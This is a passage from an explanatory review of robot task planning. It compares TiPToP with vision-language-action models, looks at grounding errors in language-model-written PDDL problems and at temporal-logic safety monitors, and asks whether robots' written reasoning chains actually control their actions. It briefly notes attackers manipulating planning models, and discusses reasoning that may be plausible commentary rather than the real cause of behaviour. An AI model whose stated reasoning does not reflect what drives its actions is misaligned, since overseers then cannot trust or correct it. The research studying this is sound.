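| Simple: move one object, no distractions | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distractors: find the right object in clutter | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
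| Semantic: "pick up the largest toy" and similar | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Multi-step: pack several objects, clear an obstacle | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All | 98 of 165 (59.4%) | 55 of 165 (33.3%) |

MIT's *Robots That Think Before They Act* gives the same overall percentages and adds that TiPToP finished 37% faster on average. The VLA often hovered over an object or repeated a grasp, while TiPToP went straight through its plan.

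TiPToP's lead over the VLA was smaller when an outside team ran the trials. A University of Pennsylvania team tested 15 of the scenes on its own robot. In total, TiPToP succeeded in 42 of those 75 trials (56%) and the VLA in 27 (36%). In the eight scenes that the developers tested themselves, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials (70%) and the VLA in nine (23%). The developers' scenes included more multi-step tasks, which may account for the larger gap, but the outside team's results are the safer estimate.

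Readable planning is also only one possible reason for TiPToP's lead. TiPToP uses a large vision-language model to identify objects from descriptions such as "the largest toy", and its developers suspect that this explains its success with distractors and complicated descriptions. π0.5-DROID received the instruction without such help. A VLA with a similar model to interpret its instructions, as π0.7 has, might have closed part of the gap. The multi-step scenes are better evidence for planning, because TiPToP had to work out that a can was in the way and move it first.

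The VLA did better than TiPToP on two tasks. TiPToP modelled a banana as its convex hull, a fat oval that rules out many good grasps. In simulation, the VLA put the banana in a bin in nine of ten attempts, and TiPToP in none. The VLA also moved red cubes to a plate in all five attempts, compared with one for TiPToP, which could not try again when a cube slipped.

### Which part failed

Shen, Kumar and colleagues ran another 173 trials to find out why TiPToP fails. It failed in 55, and the developers used logs and visualisations to assign each failure to one part of the system. The project page gives a more detailed breakdown of the failures.

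| Part of the system | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | The grasp slipped or was unstable: 20 came from the grasp network and 11 from a simpler backup method |
| Object shapes | 13 | The estimated shape was too large or too small |
| Vision-language model | 6 | It missed an object (5) or mistranslated the goal (1) |
| Planner | 5 | It found no path in time (3) or wrongly assumed that a held object would not shift (2) |

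Developers of a VLA can sort its failures by what the robot visibly did, as RoboHarness-Zero does with wrong decisions and fumbled movements, but they can't identify a faulty part inside the network. TiPToP's developers can see that better grasping would help most, and they can replace the grasping component without retraining anything else. They have already added an optional network that reconstructs dents and handles, although it takes about ten seconds per object.

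The table also suggests how much a readable plan would help someone watching the robot. Of the 55 failures, 44 involved grasps or shapes, which a list of steps does not show. An attentive reader could have caught the mistranslated goal, and perhaps the five missing objects, before the arm moved. A display of the estimated shapes might have revealed some of the 13 shape errors. In the other failures, the steps could have been sensible even though the object slid out of the gripper.

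The developers' attribution of failures is limited evidence. As with the medicine-bottle robot, they were judging their own system, and they do not report whether a second person would have assigned the failures in the same way. A failure can also have several causes. If an estimated shape is slightly wrong and the gripper then slips, either problem could be responsible. A stricter test would be to correct the suspected part, repeat the trial and see whether it succeeds.

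### What TiPToP cannot do

TiPToP's plan makes it easy to predict, but it looks at the scene only once, so it can't detect errors such as dropped crackers. Its developers propose repeating perception and planning after each step, which would let it retry a failed grasp.

TiPToP mainly picks things up and puts them down. It can't open drawers, fold clothes or handle cables. Everything relevant to the task must also be at least partly visible from a single camera position.

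Adding a skill is fairly easy if people can describe it. In less than a day, the developers taught TiPToP to wipe a whiteboard. They added an operator that requires the robot to hold an eraser, a controller that moves the eraser back and forth, and two kinds of fact. The planner could immediately combine wiping with its existing skills, and the developers did not have to change how the robot picked things up. Moving TiPToP to another type of arm took two to three hours.

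### Learning the steps without labels

The Hanoi system needed people to label transitions, and TiPToP's developers wrote its operators by hand. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both kinds of manual work. Their system, ENAP, groups similar moments in unlabelled demonstrations and identifies which groups follow one another. This produces a state machine, a diagram of phases, such as reaching, grasping and aligning, with arrows between them.

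On three real tasks, ENAP succeeded 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 59% to 76% for π0.5 after training on the same tasks. ENAP's network was about 150 times smaller. The diagram showed a loop from a failed insertion back to an earlier phase, so a reader could see that the robot would try again.

The diagram controls less than it seems to, however. For each arrow, ENAP stores the average movement from the demonstrations, and a neural network adds a correction:

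movement = average for this arrow + network's correction

The network's correction can affect where the robot goes as well as how precisely it moves. When the diagram offers two possible next phases, the network's movement determines which one follows. Someone reading the diagram can see both options but can't tell which phase will follow, much as with the bottle robot's grammar. A GPT model named the phases after looking at typical images from each group, so the names could be misleading in the same way as Lorang and colleagues' "greater".

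### Whether readability costs performance

Rudin argues that people should not assume they must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. The Hanoi and TiPToP results fit that view, since the systems with readable plans performed better. But neither system is fully interpretable, because both use neural networks to find objects and the Hanoi system also uses them for movement. The results show that a readable layer for choosing steps need not reduce performance, which is a narrower claim than Rudin's.

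The opposite expectation often draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that could use more computation had repeatedly overtaken programs into which AI researchers had built their own knowledge. Handwritten operators clearly look like built-in knowledge. If Sutton's pattern holds for robots, planners should lead while data is scarce and fall behind as VLAs get more data.

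Some newer results fit this prediction. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) introduced a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes for testing robots. *Achieving SOTA on the MolmoSpaces benchmark with Inference-Time Search* (Kumar, May 2026) reported that TiPToP had scored 46.1%, nearly twice the score of the next-best system that had not trained on data from the same simulator. By July, a VLA called WALL-OSS-0.5 had reached 41.3%. MolmoBot, a VLA that did train on data from the simulator, scored 60.1%. TiPToP also received exact distances from the simulator, which no real camera provides.

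RoboLab, a benchmark of 120 tasks run by NVIDIA, shows how quickly VLAs have improved. These are some of the scores from its leaderboard in early December 2026:

| System | Type | All tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Cosmic | Planner with neural perception | 42.3% | 31.8% |
| Phoenix | Planner with neural perception | 34.4% | 22.9% |
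| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The two VLAs from the direct comparisons are at the bottom of this table. Both planners rank above them but below BiMind v0.5. On complex tasks, where planning should matter most, BiMind and Cosmic are nearly tied, with 55 and 54 successes out of 170. Cosmic is more than 20 times smaller than BiMind, but it uses depth measurements, which BiMind does not. The best system by far is a language-model agent, but the leaderboard does not describe how it chooses its actions or how much of that process a person could read.

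Sutton's essay names search as well as learning among the methods that benefit from computation, so its argument counts less against planners than it first appears to. TiPToP searches through many possible movements in parallel. It gets most of its knowledge of objects from large networks, and can improve as they do. The handwritten part consists of a few operators and the conditions for using them.

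Readable systems may also need more computation. In the Hanoi experiment, the readable system took far less computation to train, but Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, found the reverse in a test with images of handwritten digits. Each example showed eight digits, with 1 standing for "true" and 2 for "false", and hidden rules determined the right answer. Their system had to learn to recognise the digits and discover the rules at the same time.

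It did this by trial and error. In each generation, the program made many copies of the current system, changed their rules at random, trained their networks and kept one of the best. The typical run ended with about 99% of answers correct and a set of rules that people could read. After 100 passes through the training data, an ordinary neural network also typically got more than 98% right. Thoma and colleagues' method trained at least a dozen networks for five passes each in every generation, so two generations took more training than the ordinary network's 100 passes. A run could last up to 500 generations.

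The two experiments differ in where the rules came from. People labelled the transitions for the Hanoi system, which left its solver little to infer, while Thoma and colleagues' system started with no rules. So a readable model can take little electricity to train because people have already done part of the work. Duggan and colleagues measured the electricity but not the hours people spent labelling.

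A useful plan doesn't have to be readable. *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) describes a VLA that first outputs a rough version of its coming movements and then fills in the detail, both in the same numerical code, with no words or named facts. Planning this way improved performance most on long tasks with several stages, where TiPToP also had its clearest advantage over a VLA. Some of the benefit of a planner may therefore come from looking ahead, which a neural network can learn to do in a form that an overseer can't read.

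Neither comparison tested the same robot with and without readable plans, with all else equal. The closest test compared two versions of π0, and the one given correct plans did worse than the one without them. This surprised Duggan and colleagues, because step-by-step instructions had helped π0 in earlier work. They suggest that the version without plans had partly memorised the three-block game. The plans didn't improve oversight either, because the network didn't reliably follow them.

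### Using each where it works

William Shen, one of TiPToP's main developers, told MIT, "We don't see planning and learning as competing." The two systems' failures support this view. TiPToP is good at choosing objects and ordering steps but can't recover from a slip, while π0.5-DROID can retry but often strays from the task. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) reports better results on long household tasks when a conventional motion planner moves the robot between places and a VLA handles the objects.

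Shen, Kumar and colleagues suggest using VLAs as skills within TiPToP, so that a VLA could open a drawer and the planner could then pack it. The planner would need a description of when the VLA's `open-drawer` works and what it changes. A person could write that the gripper must be empty and that the drawer will be open afterwards. But a VLA may open one drawer and fail on the next because the handle is shiny, and nobody yet knows how to write a precondition that accounts for such failures.

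## Language models that write the planner's problem

TiPToP uses a vision-language model to name the objects and translate the instruction into a goal. In other systems, a neural model writes the whole planning problem: the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. A classical planner then solves it. People usually still write the operators.

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried this with text alone. They described a stack of five blocks to GPT-4 and asked for a plan to rearrange them. The plan put block 2 on block 5, which already had block 3 on top. When they asked for a PDDL problem instead, GPT-4 made up a fact, `(empty)`, and left out the fact that block 1 was on the table. After they added one worked example to the prompt, it wrote a file that the planner could solve. On 20 block puzzles, GPT-4 succeeded 90% of the time with a planner and 30% alone. Without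 the worked example, GPT-4 with a planner solved no problems of any of the seven kinds they tried.

### From a photograph to a plan

*Vision-Language Interpreter for Robot Task Planning* (2023) replaced the written description of the scene with a photograph. Siburian, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning*, extended that system to a cooking robot with two arms. It works in six steps:

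1. Name the objects. A vision model draws labelled boxes around the cucumber, the knife and so on.
2. State the facts. Another model uses the image and the boxes to write facts such as `(At cucumber tray)`.
3. State the goal. The model translates the instruction into facts that should be true at the end.
4. Plan. A classical planner searches for a sequence of steps.
5. Validate. A motion planner tests whether the arms can carry out each step without colliding.
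6. Repair. If planning fails, the model receives the error message and revises the problem.

For example, one arm might be unable to fetch the knife without hitting the other arm. The model can then add `(CanNotReach a_bot knife knife_holder)`, and the planner looks for a plan in which the other arm takes the knife. In simulated tasks, up to three rounds of repair raised the success rate from 45% to about 78%. The system did 17.5 percentage points better on average than one in which the language model chose the steps itself. Repair did not fix some mistakes, such as when the vision model mistook an apple for a tomato or the language model wrote the opposite of the condition needed.

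### A full glass recorded as empty

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a glass upside down in the rack. Besides `pick-up`, the robot has two operators. `pour-out` requires a full glass in the gripper and makes it empty. `turn-over` requires an empty glass in the gripper and puts it upside down in the rack. The glass is full of water, which is hard to see in the photograph, and the model writes this problem:

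```
(:objects glass table rack)
(:init (on glass table) (hand-empty) (empty glass))
(:goal (upside-down glass rack))
```

The planner returns two steps:

1. `pick-up glass table`
2. `turn-over glass rack`

The file has no syntax errors, every precondition holds in the recorded state, and the plan reaches the goal, but the robot spills the water. If the model had written `(full glass)`, the same planner would have put `pour-out` between the two steps.

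The plan would be correct if the glass were empty, but the glass is full. This mismatch between the starting facts and the real kitchen is the grounding problem. An overseer who reads the plan sees the right object, a sensible order and the right destination. The false fact is in the list of starting facts, which the screen may not show. The only sign of it in the plan is the missing `pour-out` step, which the overseer can notice only by knowing that the glass is full. Someone in the kitchen can look at the glass, but a remote overseer with the same photograph as the model may make the same mistake.

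A validator is a program that checks a plan against the written problem. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one that checks the format first, then the preconditions, any safety rules and finally the goal, all without observing the glass itself.

| Error | Example | Do the planner or validator catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or unknown name | The plan mentions a "tumbler" that is not in the file | Yes |
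| Unmet precondition | `turn-over` comes before `pick-up` | Yes |
| Unreachable goal | The file lists the glass as neither full nor empty | Yes, the planner finds no plan |
| False fact | The file lists the full glass as empty | No |
| Misread goal | The user meant a different glass | No |
| Missing goal | The user asked for two glasses and the file has one | No |

*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured separately whether a file compiled, whether the planner found a plan, and whether that plan worked in the true scene. In one test, which used photographs of real blocks from four viewpoints, every file compiled, but many led to no plan or to one that failed. The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. For example, they might record that a block was on the table but not that its top was clear, so the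 planner could not use that block. With GPT-5.2, the starting facts were about as accurate as the goals, while a weaker model, Qwen3-VL, was clearly worse at the starting facts.

### NSDL: training the model that judges the scene

If a false fact is consistent with the rest of the file, no error message will trigger a repair. *NSDL* (Neuro-Symbolic Division of Labor; Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model that judges the scene. The system plans for teams of simulated robots with different abilities. Its main version uses a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, which receives the instruction, one image and a description of the team.

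The model writes a plan sketch instead of a PDDL problem. It lists the goals and marks each as "active" or "skip", with a one-sentence reason. For example, the goal of putting a plate on the table should be marked "skip" if the plate is already there. The sketch also lists the intended steps and which robot will do each one.

The model can call an object detector for evidence and a solver to complete the sketch. The solver applies fixed rules to fill in missing steps. If a robot has to put an apple in a closed cabinet, the solver adds a step to open the cabinet. If one robot picks up an object and another has to put it down, the solver adds a handover. It then works out the timing, or rejects the sketch and returns a reason. Unlike a PDDL planner, the solver receives neither the starting facts nor the goal. It also never changes the model's decisions, so it cannot correct a wrong one.

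Tan and colleagues trained the model on examples that included the solver's replies, then refined it with reinforcement learning. They tested it on VIKI-L2, a public benchmark, and on their own LOCUS-Bench, which separately varies the difficulty of judging the scene and of organising the steps. Both benchmarks replay each plan in a symbolic simulation and fail any plan longer than the reference plan.

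| System | VIKI-L2, familiar tasks | VIKI-L2, new tasks | LOCUS-Bench, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIKI-R: a network writes the whole plan | 95.2% | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| Fixed rules judge which goals are done | 63.7% | 40.6% | 41.5% |
| NSDL's model without the solver | 98.2% | 87.1% | 31.5% |
| NSDL | 97.8% | 97.0% | 51.3% |

VIKI-R was not trained on LOCUS-Bench, so its score there is not a fair comparison. On the new VIKI-L2 tasks, NSDL scores almost 64 percentage points higher than VIKI-R. NSDL's model scores 54 points higher than VIKI-R even without the solver, so most of the improvement comes from the training. The solver matters more on LOCUS-Bench, where many tasks require robots to cooperate.

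When the solver received correct sketches, it solved 97.6% of LOCUS-Bench tasks, so nearly all of NSDL's failures came from the model's judgements. Before reinforcement learning, NSDL failed 271 of the 560 tasks, and the automatic checks rejected only one of those plans. In 55 of the failures, a robot tried to take something out of a closed cabinet, and in 24, the plan included an object that did not exist. Another 143 plans ran to the end but left a goal unmet.

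The model also missed 230 goals that needed action, and 91% of them were missing from its list. Replacing the detector's output with correct positions did not reduce the number of unlisted goals. An overseer can check a "skip" and its reason against the scene, but has to go through the instruction themselves to notice an unlisted goal.

### How well language models plan alone

GPT-4's failure with five blocks is out of date. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, solved 587 of 600 puzzles with three to five blocks, according to comparison figures in *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026).

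Planning from photographs is harder. He et al. also had GPT-5.2 write the steps directly, without PDDL, and its success rate was low on all three benchmarks. However, they limited answers to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which left little room to work out plans that averaged 12 steps on the real blocks.

Small models can learn to plan within a narrow range of tasks. Xu and colleagues trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on plans that their validator had accepted. The trained models are small enough to run on a robot's own computer and don't write out any reasoning before they plan, but only 70.5% to 76.0% of their plans reached the goal and obeyed a safety rule.

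A larger general-purpose model does not necessarily do better. Tan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same detector and solver as NSDL, and it averaged 16.8% on LOCUS-Bench. The checks rejected 43% of its plans. Terra had no training on the benchmark or its unusual plan format, which probably explains part of the gap.

Current models can therefore plan short tasks from text without help, but they have been much less reliable with images. None of these tests involved one of the strongest models of late 2026 working on a long task with ample time to reason, so such a model might need a planner less than these results suggest. A planner would still make oversight easier, because its plans satisfy every written precondition and people can read the plans' assumptions in the problem file.

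### Looking again and asking the user

A PDDL file either lists a glass as empty or doesn't, even if the vision model was only 60% sure. Wei and AbdAlmageed keep the uncertainty by giving each fact a number between 0 and 1. A block might get 0.6 for resting on the red block and 0.4 for resting on the table. Their program tries out moves with these numbers, then adjusts both the moves and the vision network to get closer to the goal. On 100 blurred images, adjusting the network raised the number of solved puzzles from 59 to 83. On 100 clear images, the program solved every puzzle with or without this adjustment. Adjusting the network to suit the goal could lead the program to record whatever facts make the goal easier to reach, so the researchers penalise large departures from the network's first reading.

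Other robots look again. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, give each step a confidence score:

confidence = plausibility × logic

A language model estimates the plausibility. The logic score is 1 if a planner can fit the step into a valid plan, given what the robot has observed, and 0 if it can't. If the result is below a threshold, the robot first gathers more information, for example by checking whether a drawer is open. In *PLanAR* (2026), a failed check makes the robot take a close-up with its wrist camera and plan again.

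The confidence score would help if the robot had no record of what was in the glass. But if the record wrongly contains `(empty glass)`, turning the glass over is plausible and logically valid, so the score would be high and the robot would spill the water.

When a goal is unclear, the system should ask the user what they mean. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models from 2025 on 90 goals in everyday language, most of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Half the goals had no valid translation, and the prompt instructed the models to decline any that were too ambiguous or that the available facts could not express. The models handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 it should have declined. Only one answer across all the tests had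 invalid syntax, so a syntax check would have missed nearly every mistake. The models could explain why they declined a goal but could not ask a follow-up question, which Balyo and colleagues leave to future work.

### Checking a plan against safety rules

The glass robot's owner might want a rule that applies to every plan, such as "never turn over a full glass". Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. It combines facts with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

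Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, used GPT-4 to translate English rules into temporal logic. A monitor then checked each action that a language model proposed. One example was "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", which became:

¬ grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the robot must not hold the pie until the salmon is in the freezer. Suppose the language model proposes picking up the pie first. That would make `grabbed(pie)` true while `in(salmon, freezer)` is still false, so the monitor blocks the action. The language model is then given an explanation of the problem and has to propose another action. If the robot puts the salmon away first, the rule is satisfied and it can pick up the pie at any later time.

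Even this short formula differs from the English. It replaces "fridge" with "freezer", and its "until" operator, U, requires the salmon to reach the freezer eventually, so a robot that only wiped the table would break the rule. Yang and colleagues elsewhere use a weaker form of "until" that doesn't have this requirement.

In simulated household tasks, a language model with the rules in its prompt followed them 56% of the time. Adding the monitor raised compliance to 94%, and to 100% when experts had verified the formulas. Wrong translations also kept the robot from completing legitimate tasks. In a simpler test with four rooms, it completed 76% of its tasks with unverified formulas and 98% with verified ones.

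People may find verification difficult. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would always lead a simulated robot to win a game of capture the flag. Each question had three possible answers, and participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve rules, including bad ones, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better but were particularly prone to overconfidence. Presenting the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. The rules had 17 to 49 symbols, more than the one about the pie.

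Later systems apply such rules in other ways. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% when attackers had manipulated the planning model. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that checks its planned path against a temporal-logic rule learned from demonstrations. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is for everyday planning rather than robots, lets people separate strict rules from preferences. It tests the strict rules with model checking and uses a language model to judge the preferences.

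All these checks depend on the information they receive. Yang and colleagues' monitor got its facts from the simulator, which had the true position of every object. In the kitchen, the rule against turning over a full glass would not prevent the spill, because the robot's record lists the glass as empty.

### Symbols as a shared language

The planner needs symbols to work, but a neural network may not. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that machines should communicate in symbols even if they don't reason in them. People need to advise a machine and understand its explanations. Without symbols, they would have to learn the machine's internal code or exchange raw material such as images and video, which takes too much effort for decisions with many steps. In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024),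 pointing at scenes from the past would be a cumbersome way to explain why you took an earlier flight than someone expected.

The symbols also have to mean something to the people who use them. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that symbols a machine invents for its own efficiency may be meaningless to people. The `p1` that the Tower of Hanoi solver produced is an example. They propose collecting words from people and training classifiers to recognise when each word applies. The machine can then build an approximate symbolic model of its own decisions and use it to answer questions.

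The main objection is that this model explains the machine's behavior after the fact, so it may be plausible without matching how the machine actually made its decision. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that the links between words and data will be "noisy at best" and that the vocabulary will usually be incomplete. If a robot avoids a glass because of a reflection but has no word for reflections, its explanation may use another word that is wrong. One of their systems attaches a level of uncertainty to its explanations and can detect when its vocabulary is inadequate for an explanation. People can then supply new words, but this does not guarantee that the next explanation will be faithful.

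In a system with a classical planner, the symbols determine the plan. An overseer who finds that `(empty glass)` was false knows why the robot left out `pour-out`. If a neural network controls the robot and a separate model reports "the glass was empty", the overseer cannot tell whether the network mistook a full glass for an empty one or never considered what was in the glass.

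## Robots that write out their reasoning before acting

Some VLAs write a few sentences about the scene and the next step before they move. The part of the network that computes the movement then receives those sentences as an input. Researchers call this text a reasoning chain. If it guides the movement, an overseer can read it as a plan and rewrite it when it is wrong. Otherwise, it is only a plausible commentary on a decision that the network made in some other way.

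### Embodied Chain-of-Thought

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the idea from language models that reason in words before they answer. Their VLA writes about the overall plan, the current subtask, the motion it requires and what the camera shows, and only then outputs a movement. For the cup task, a chain might look like this:

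```
Plan:     open the door, pick up the cup, put it in the cupboard
Subtask:  open the door, because it is still closed
Motion:   move left and forward
Visible:  cup at (112, 140), door handle at (61, 88)
```

Existing robot recordings contained no written reasoning, so the researchers used other pre-trained models to help add it afterwards. The VLA then learned to predict the chain of reasoning and, directly after it, the movement. These chains were reconstructions of why a movement might have made sense, not reasoning that the demonstrators had used. Writing them can also slow the robot down considerably.

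In one experiment, people gave feedback on a reasoning chain that had gone wrong, and the robot continued from a rewritten version. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such rewrite per attempt raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. The rewrites changed text that the acting network had generated for its own use, whereas spoken corrections to π0.7 replace the output of a separate planning network. The result shows that a person can steer this robot through its chain, but it is weaker evidence about whether the chain accounts for the robot's actions when nobody edits it.

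### What would make the text faithful

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning. Reasoning can be either without the other. Learning to write about door handles might help a network recognise them, even if the text doesn't affect its actions. Another robot might follow its text exactly and perform worse because the text is wrong.

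Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when someone changes the text. They divide a chain into steps *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, which for a car are a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre. Suppose someone overwrites step *j* with *z′*, and the model writes any later steps from there. The chain is faithful if

p(a | do(zⱼ = z′), o, earlier steps) = average of p(a | zₖ)

where *a* is the action, *o* is what the sensors report, and the average covers the later steps the model might write. The sensor data *o* appear on the left but not on the right, so they may affect the action only through the text. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera images must offer no route back to keeping the lane.

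Requiring a robot arm to act on its written reasoning alone is too strict, because the arm also needs images to locate things the text doesn't. The words "open the door", for example, don't give the handle's position to the nearest centimetre. A more practical standard is that the text determines what the robot does and the images determine only how it does it. The Tower of Hanoi planner met this standard by design, since its plan determined which positions the controller received.

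A VLA with a reasoning chain has no such restriction. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, write the design as

P(A, R | V, L) = P(R | V, L) × P(A | V, L, R)

with *V* for the images, *L* for the instruction, *R* for the chain and *A* for the actions. The last factor still contains *V* and *L*. The network can therefore work out a movement from the images and the instruction and disregard *R*, and only experiments can show whether it does.

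### Repairing a wrong instruction through the text

Trinh and colleagues ran such an experiment on DeepThinkVLA, Yin and colleagues' model, a VLA with 2.9 billion parameters that controls a simulated arm. It writes a new chain of reasoning before each set of ten movements. All ten tasks took place in the same scene, so the robot could not tell from the images which one it was supposed to do.

The researchers swapped object names in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, the model wrote its reasoning chain from this wrong instruction. In another, the researchers inserted the chain the model would have written for the correct instruction. They ran 600 episodes of each condition.

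| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

With the correct chain, success recovered by 47.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8). All ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. Inserting a different chain would have had no effect if the chain had only repeated information already in the images.

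Success was still 38.0 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points, so the chain controlled the robot less than they expected. The instruction probably still influenced the robot directly, although some failures may have come from the conflict between the two texts or from the way the researchers inserted the chain. They did not test an empty chain, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from removing wrong text and how much from supplying correct text.

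A channel that transmits repairs also transmits errors.

The text was likely to have more influence in these tasks because language alone determined the goal. In most of the benchmark's other tasks, the goal depends less on language and more on the scene. The text's influence also depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which other researchers gave models a reasoning chain for one task and an instruction for another. One VLA, GraspVLA, did the chain's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none.

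### When reasoning helps the robot act

DeepThinkVLA examines why reasoning chains had brought earlier robots only small and uneven gains. It starts from π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs its movements one token at a time, like text. Adding a chain to π0-FAST lowered its average success on the LIBERO benchmark from 85.5% to 81.3% and quadrupled the computing time. The DeepThinkVLA model still writes its chain word by word, but it then outputs all 70 numbers for the next ten movements at once. It succeeded 96.8% of the time and took 1.4 times as long as π0-FAST.

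The second condition, according to Yin and colleagues, is that the model must learn by reinforcement from whether its attempts succeed. Without this, they argue, the written reasoning only imitates the style of the training text and has no effect on the actions. To support this, they tested models with limits on a simulated arm's joints, so that the same steps required different movements. The success rate of π0-FAST fell by 31.6 points. DeepThinkVLA's fell by 32.0 points without reinforcement learning and by 24.4 with it.

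The same experiment contains a more direct test, in which placeholders replaced the chain.

| DeepThinkVLA with limited joints | With its chain | With placeholders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 60.5% | 4.3 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 68.8% | 3.8 points |

Hiding the written reasoning hurt the robot's performance about as much before reinforcement learning as after it, so the figures don't support the claim that the reasoning had no influence before that training. Reinforcement learning clearly made the robot more robust, but it did so whether or not the reasoning was hidden.

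Other results suggest that the text helps mostly during training. Before reinforcement learning and with normal joints, a version of the model that never used chains succeeded 92.7% of the time. The version trained with chains succeeded 96.8% of the time, and about 96.4% when placeholders hid the text, so nearly all of the benefit remained without a chain to follow. In Foutter and colleagues' terms, learning to write the text was functional, whether or not the robot used the text to decide.

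Random text did much more harm than placeholders, lowering success to 85.1% on average and to 60.2% on the kind of tasks that Trinh and colleagues used. Yin and colleagues infer that the network follows a chain of reasoning when it has one and otherwise relies on the images. Deleting the text has little effect and changing it has a large one, so a researcher who tried only one of these would misjudge how much the text matters.

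Most of this evidence comes from simulation. On a physical two-armed robot, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 27 of 60 trials. That version was trained without reinforcement learning, because the trial and error it requires would have been unsafe.

### Alpamayo's reasons for its driving

Much of the work on faithfulness is about cars, partly because NVIDIA has released a family of driving VLAs called Alpamayo that anyone can test. An Alpamayo model writes a sentence about what the car should do and why, such as slowing down for a red light, then outputs the car's path for the next few seconds.

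Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each reason fitted the scene. The researchers checked which version's path was closer to the one a human driver had taken. Steering improved most reliably when the new reasoning was better, but driving also improved in many cases where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers call the link between better reasoning and better driving inconclusive, and one annotator's judgements of 200 samples are too little evidence to settle the question.

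Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text directly. They measured how far each edit moved the path, on average, beyond the shift that a harmless paraphrase caused. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. These are the results for two of their four models on the same set of driving events:

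| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 m | under 0.01 m |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 m | 0.10 m |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 m | 0.64 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 m | 0.60 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.48 m |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA needs some text in that position, but the text's meaning has little effect on what it does. Alpamayo 1.5, like DeepThinkVLA, can work without its text but behaves differently when the meaning changes. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the end of its path by about two metres, a considerable distance on a road, but blanking the cameras moved it by more than nine.

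Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5, this was true in only 71 of 155. AutoVLA's text therefore predicts the car's direction well, even though changing the text has little effect on the path. This is possible because the network can derive both the text and the path from the same images. An overseer could use such text to predict where the car will go, but couldn't reliably correct its path by editing the text.

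The figure for Alpamayo probably makes its text look worse than it is, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, which can mislead on a bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but the road curved to the right, and the car had moved about a metre and a half to the left within its lane.

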